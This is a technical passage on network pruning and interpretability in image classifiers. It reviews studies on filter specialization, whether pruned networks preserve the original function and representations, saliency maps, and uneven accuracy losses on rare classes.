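*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, uses the term local specialization instead of modularity for what it measures. It distinguishes local specialization from clusterability, which is how cleanly the graph of filters divides into groups. A network has local specialization if its highly connected groups also perform subtasks. The paper reports that image classifiers, including ones trained on ImageNet, are often both highly clusterable and locally specialized. The distinction is useful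 because a clean division of the graph describes only connections, and linking it to function requires a test such as ablation.

### Separate filters for faces and objects

A network trained on two tasks allows a clearer test, since each group of filters should matter for one task and not the other. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognize both faces and objects, then ranked the filters by importance for each task. Removing the highest-ranked filters for either task mainly damaged performance on that task.

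The network had separated the tasks without being explicitly trained to. Dobs and colleagues also found that networks trained only on faces or only on objects did poorly on the other task, which suggests that the two tasks benefit from different features. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

This is stronger evidence of separate functions than a drop in overall accuracy, because each task serves as a control for the other. Removing a group of generally important filters would damage performance on both. But the experiment grouped filters by their effects on the tasks, so it doesn't show that clustering activations could have found the same groups.

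Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tested something close to that on the VGG-16 from the earlier study. They used four standard measures to score how much more strongly each filter responded to faces than to other things, and compared these scores with a ranking based on removing filters. In the last convolutional layer, the measure that best matched the removal ranking, a ratio like the class selectivity index, had a correlation with it of only −0.29. The correlation is probably negative because rank 1 is the most important filter, but it is weak either way. The other three measures gave rankings that resembled each other more than they resembled the effects of removal.

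The four measures also gave different counts of face filters. One selected up to 35% of the filters in a layer. When applied to single positions in the feature maps instead of whole filters, the ratio selected up to 20% of positions and the others selected no more than 3%.

Despite these differences, the filters selected by each measure carried about the same information. Lado and Dobs used each measure to select 96 filters from the last convolutional layer, then trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from the filters' activations. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four sets. They do not report the accuracy for 96 random filters, so many other sets might have done as well. The new classifier can also use information that the original network ignores.

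## Judging whether a pruned network still explains the original

Researchers usually study a pruned network to explain the original one. This depends on whether the pruned network is as accurate as the original, computes the same function (gives the same output for the same image), and reaches that output by the same internal steps. These are separate claims, because a pruned network can be as accurate as the original but make different mistakes, or give all the same outputs but use its filters differently.

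Both can happen in the four-filter example. The original network computes *s* = *A* + *B*/3 + 2*C* and outputs "yes" when *s* is above 3. Greedy pruning removed A and D, which left *s* = *B*/3 + 2*C*. Suppose fine-tuning then doubles B's weight to 2/3. The table adds a new image, where A is 2, B is 6 and the other filters are 0.

| Network | Scores on images 1–4 | Accuracy on images 1–4 | Score on the new image | B's contribution to image 1 |
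|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 100% | 4 (yes) | 4 |
| Pruned | 4, 6, 4, 0 | 100% | 2 (no) | 4 |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 8, 6, 6, 0 | 100% | 4 (yes) | 8 |

All three networks are equally accurate on the probe images, but the pruned one gives a different output for the new image. Fine-tuning restores the original scores on all five images by making B compute what A and B used to compute together.

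### A test for each claim

Accuracy on held-out images tests only the first claim. For example, Malik and colleagues describe their attribution-guided pruning as preserving transparency, but they measured only accuracy.

To test the second claim, the investigator counts how often the pruned and original networks give the same answer to the same image, including the same wrong answer. Any two accurate networks will agree on most images, so the count needs a baseline. A good baseline is how often the original agrees with an unpruned network of the same design that was trained separately. If the pruned network agrees with the original no more often than that, it has kept nothing specific to the original.

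For a single class, raw agreement is even less informative because both networks reject most images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If each network labels 1% of images "lorikeet", the agreement expected by chance is 98.02%, so an observed agreement of 99% gives a kappa of only 0.49.

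In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) tested how closely pruned networks resemble their unpruned parent, using separately trained networks as a baseline. They pruned and retrained classifiers in rounds, with two methods that remove single weights and two that remove filters. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they hid the least informative pixels one by one until a tenth remained, then tested whether one network could classify an image from the pixels that mattered to another. They also compared the networks' predictions on images with random noise. In both tests, pruned networks resembled their parent more than a separately trained network did.

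That is good evidence that pruning preserves much of the original function. But a network that stayed accurate on ordinary test images after losing many weights or filters could often lose far fewer before its accuracy dropped on corrupted images. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if the images might change in unexpected ways after deployment.

A pruned network can also differ from the original when part of an image is missing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, masked different combinations of image patches and broke down the score for the correct class into interactions. An interaction is the effect of a particular set of patches, either when all of them are visible or when at least one is. They pruned two CIFAR-10 classifiers without retraining. ResNet-56 could lose 14.6% of its parameters, and VGG-19 59.8%,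 with accuracy still around 92%. Up to that point, the networks kept about 82% of the interactions among one to three patches, measured by strength, but only about 30% of those among four or more.

Accuracy held because the lost interactions almost cancelled out in the total score. Li, Zhang and colleagues compare these interactions to noise, partly because complex interactions rarely reappeared in a second network trained on different images. But the pruned networks no longer compute the same function as the originals on partly masked images.

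To test the third claim, the investigator has to look inside both networks. Each surviving filter has a known counterpart in the original, so the investigator can run the same images through both networks and correlate the two filters' activations. A low correlation shows that the filter has changed or receives different inputs. A high correlation is not enough to support the claim, because later layers may use the filter's output differently. The investigator therefore also needs to switch the filter off in each network and compare the effects on the class scores. In the example, B's activations are identical in all three networks, but switching B off lowers the score of image 1 by 4 in the original and by 8 in the fine-tuned network.

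Activations can be misleading. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest 95% of the weights from a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays, without retraining it. In the layer they examined, the share of activations close to zero fell from 58.4% to 3.4%. However, the share of slopes of the class score with respect to those activations that were close to zero rose from 29.2% to practically 100%. The filters were still active, but small changes in their activity hardly affected the class score.

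Neither comparison covers the filters that pruning removed. In the original network, A supplies half of the score on image 1, and no test of the surviving filters would reveal that.

### How fine-tuning gives filters new roles

Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error. Suppose the error in the four-filter example is half the sum of the squared differences between the pruned network's scores and the original's. Without A, the scores are 4 too low on image 1 and 2 too low on image 3. Ignoring the sign, the slope for B's weight is the sum of each shortfall times B's activation on that image, which is 4 × 12 + 2 × 6 = 60. For C's weight, it is 4 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

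One training step with a learning rate of 1/180 therefore raises B's weight from 1/3 to 2/3, and C's by only about 0.01. B replaces A because it is the most active surviving filter on the images affected by A's removal. In a real network, fine-tuning also changes the weights inside filters, so it can alter what a filter detects as well as how later layers use it.

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, tested how far this adaptation can make up for a bad choice of filters. They pruned every convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, working from the last layer to the first. They fine-tuned the network for one pass through the data after each layer, and for 12 passes through a tenth of the training images at the end. The original accuracy was 69%. The last column gives the result when the final fine-tuning used all the training images.

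| Filters selected by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| L1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
| Share of zeros | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 67.1% |
| Slope of the error | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Only the L1 norm clearly beat random choice, and fine-tuning on all the images almost erased its lead. On ResNet-50, random choice did slightly better than the L1 norm at every level. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) also reports that random pruning is not much worse than the best methods.

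Choosing filters for particular classes did not help either. Mittal and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned VGG-16 for only 52 of the ImageNet classes. With half the filters removed, accuracy was 79.5% when they chose filters using a score based on those classes and 82.0% when they chose at random.

Recovery after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the surviving filters were the essential part of the original network. Mittal and colleagues did not examine what individual filters did before pruning and after fine-tuning. But removing a random half of the filters must have removed many that the original relied on, so the surviving filters presumably took over some of the removed filters' functions.

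Fine-tuning only some layers can limit these changes, as in the AlexNet study, where the pruned layer's weights stayed fixed. Another way is distillation, which trains the pruned network to match the original's outputs rather than the correct labels. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes patches and does not rely on stacks of convolutional filters. With 70% of the weights removed, the average divergence from the original's predictions was 0.15 after distillation and 0.72 after fine-tuning.

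Zhang also fine-tuned the transformer without pruning it, and its predictions diverged from the original's by 0.75. Most of the change in the pruned network after ordinary fine-tuning could therefore have come from the extra training. The network's internal units showed the same pattern. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the units most important to a class separated it from other classes with a score of 0.853 in the original, 0.773 after fine-tuning alone and 0.791 after pruning and fine-tuning. Comparing only the original and pruned networks would wrongly attribute the drop to pruning. Any study of a fine-tuned pruned network therefore needs an unpruned control with the same extra training.

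### Does pruning make a network easier to read?

Pruning might make a network easier to interpret by removing clutter, or harder by leaving it fewer weights to represent several concepts. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested both possibilities on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In each round, they removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained. They then counted how many of the 2,048 units in the last group of layers matched a labelled concept, using an earlier version of the overlap method that Bau and colleagues used for the ski-resort filters.

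In three networks trained from different starting weights, the count stayed about the same until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained, when accuracy also began to fall. Pruning neither helped nor harmed interpretability before that point.

The number of interpretable units can stay stable while the units themselves change. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept, although accuracy fell by only about a percentage point. The retraining method left unusual room for units to change, and Frankle and Bau did not report how many would have changed if they had retrained the unpruned network in the same way.

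Using a different measure, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) also found no overall benefit from pruning. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, they pruned weights and larger structures from GoogLeNet and found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and an automated interpretability score. Networks with extremely low accuracy could still score high, so the score doesn't measure whether an explanation accounts for correct decisions.

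Two studies from 2025 examined saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an answer. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, pruned two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and two transformers, ViT-B/32 and SwinV2. They trained all four on ImageNet, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained until almost none were left. They compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects by two measures:

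- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total relevance that lies inside the outline. If a map has a total relevance of 10, and 7 of that is on the dog, the score is 0.7.
- Relevance rank accuracy uses only the most relevant pixels. If the dog covers 1,000 pixels, it is the share of the 1,000 most relevant pixels that lie on the dog.

Removing 15% of ResNet18's weights improved both accuracy and the map scores, a "sweet spot" that ResNet50 reached at 25.8%. In both networks, heavier pruning reduced accuracy while the map scores held steady or rose. SwinV2 had only a partial sweet spot, at 50%, and ViT-B/32 had none. The transformers' map scores generally fell along with their accuracy.

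These measures assume that a good map highlights the object. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a correct map would highlight the water and score badly. A higher score could therefore mean that the maps became more accurate, or that retraining made the network rely more on the object. In the second case, the pruned network would be a worse guide to the original. Cassano and colleagues also tested many pruning levels, so some would probably beat the original by chance.

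Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, examined saliency maps and concepts in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained. Accuracy hardly depended on the amount of pruning. It was 84.15% in the unpruned network, between 83.08% and 85.58% at the five pruning levels they tested, and 83.99% at the heaviest level, which removed 70% of the weights.

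Suwal and colleagues used two kinds of saliency map, plain gradients and integrated gradients. With light pruning, both became more concentrated on a few pixels, most strongly at about 10% of weights removed for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients. To test whether the maps were faithful, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly accuracy fell. By this test, plain gradients were most faithful at 20% pruning, while integrated gradients improved only beyond 30% and were most faithful at 50 to 70%.

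To compare concepts, they split the network's activations on pictures of parachutes into ten recurring patterns. In the original network, the main patterns were brightly coloured canopies against blue sky. These largely survived 10 to 20% pruning. From 30%, patterns began to mix parachutes with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. The network with 30% of its weights removed was the most accurate, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed this change.

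The evidence on concepts is suggestive but not strong. It comes from one class, and Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye. Also, resetting the weights to random values before retraining produces a largely new network.

Zhang's results with a transformer also cast doubt on tests that remove pixels. These tests normally rate a saliency map as better if the network loses confidence faster when the map's highest-ranked pixels are deleted. After pruning, the network lost confidence faster both when Zhang deleted those pixels and when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The map's advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 with 70% of weights removed and 0.01 with 90% removed. The pruned network had become more fragile, and its maps had not improved. Suwal and colleagues do not report a comparison with random order, so fragility might account for some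 of the apparent gain in faithfulness under heavy pruning.

Pruning did not simplify the transformer's decisions either. Its weights divided more cleanly into groups, but the share of units needed to reproduce its decisions about one class rose slightly, from 15.0% to 15.8%.

### From single weights to whole filters

Most of these studies pruned individual weights, which leaves every filter in place but can change the pattern it detects. Frankle and Bau expected that removing whole filters might give quite different results. A network with fewer filters has less room for separate concepts, but if pruning removes mainly useless filters, a larger share of the remaining filters should be interpretable.

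The pruning levels don't carry over to filter pruning either. Removing 30% of the filters from two neighbouring layers removes about 51% of the weights between them (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), so a sweet spot at 15% or 25.8% of weights can't be used to choose how many filters to remove. The finding that accuracy can hold while the internal representation changes does carry over, because it depends on retraining rather than on whether weights or filters are pruned. The random-pruning experiments, which removed whole filters, support the same conclusion.

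### Errors behind a stable average

A pruned network can also lose much of its accuracy on particular classes and images while its average accuracy barely changes. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, removing the smallest weights during training. They flagged a class if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average, and an image if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the unpruned ones.

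| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes flagged (of 1,000) | Images flagged (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The significance test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance. When the weights were rounded, which barely changes the network, 58 classes and 2,019 images were flagged. The results for 30% pruning are therefore little different from noise. The evidence is strong from 70% pruning upwards. At 70%, accuracy had fallen by less than two points, but more than a third of the classes had changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.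 On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected just two.

The flagged images were hard for unpruned networks too, which classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the flagged images required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. About 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Some of this follows from how the images were selected, because a network's answer changes most easily on images where it was already undecided.

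Hooker and colleagues trained the pruned and unpruned networks separately, so their results show what sparse networks tend to get wrong rather than what a given network loses through pruning. Khalid and colleagues came closer to measuring that loss when they applied four pruning methods to two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, trained on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. With every method, including random pruning, performance generally fell earlier and further on rare conditions than on common ones.

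The comparison between methods is less clear, because only two of the four involved training after pruning. Estimates for the rarest conditions are also noisy. For example, only 55 of the 21,081 test X-rays show a calcified aorta.

Pruning does not always cause large, uneven losses of accuracy between groups. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found that gradual pruning can remove 90 to 95% of the weights without significantly increasing any of their measures of bias. Where bias did increase, the network's outputs were also more uncertain. Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, trace uneven losses to differences between groups in the slope and curvature of the error, and report a retraining method that largely corrects them.

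An investigator can check for uneven damage by comparing each group's loss with the overall loss, as *Balancing Act* (2023) proposes. If Acc<sub>g</sub> is the accuracy on group *g* and Acc is the accuracy on all images, the excess loss is

$$\psi_g = \big(\mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{original}} - \mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{pruned}}\big) - \big(\mathrm{Acc}^{\text{original}} - \mathrm{Acc}^{\text{pruned}}\big)$$

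If accuracy falls by 1 point overall but by 21 points on lorikeets, the excess loss for lorikeets is 20 points. The pruned network is then a poor basis for explaining how the original recognized them.

Zhang shows how to trace such a loss to particular weights. Removing 70% of the transformer's weights without retraining lowered its accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Zhang then restored only the removed weights that connected units the original network needed for that class, a few percent of the total, and accuracy returned to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring such weights reversed 93% of the total drop in the log probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.
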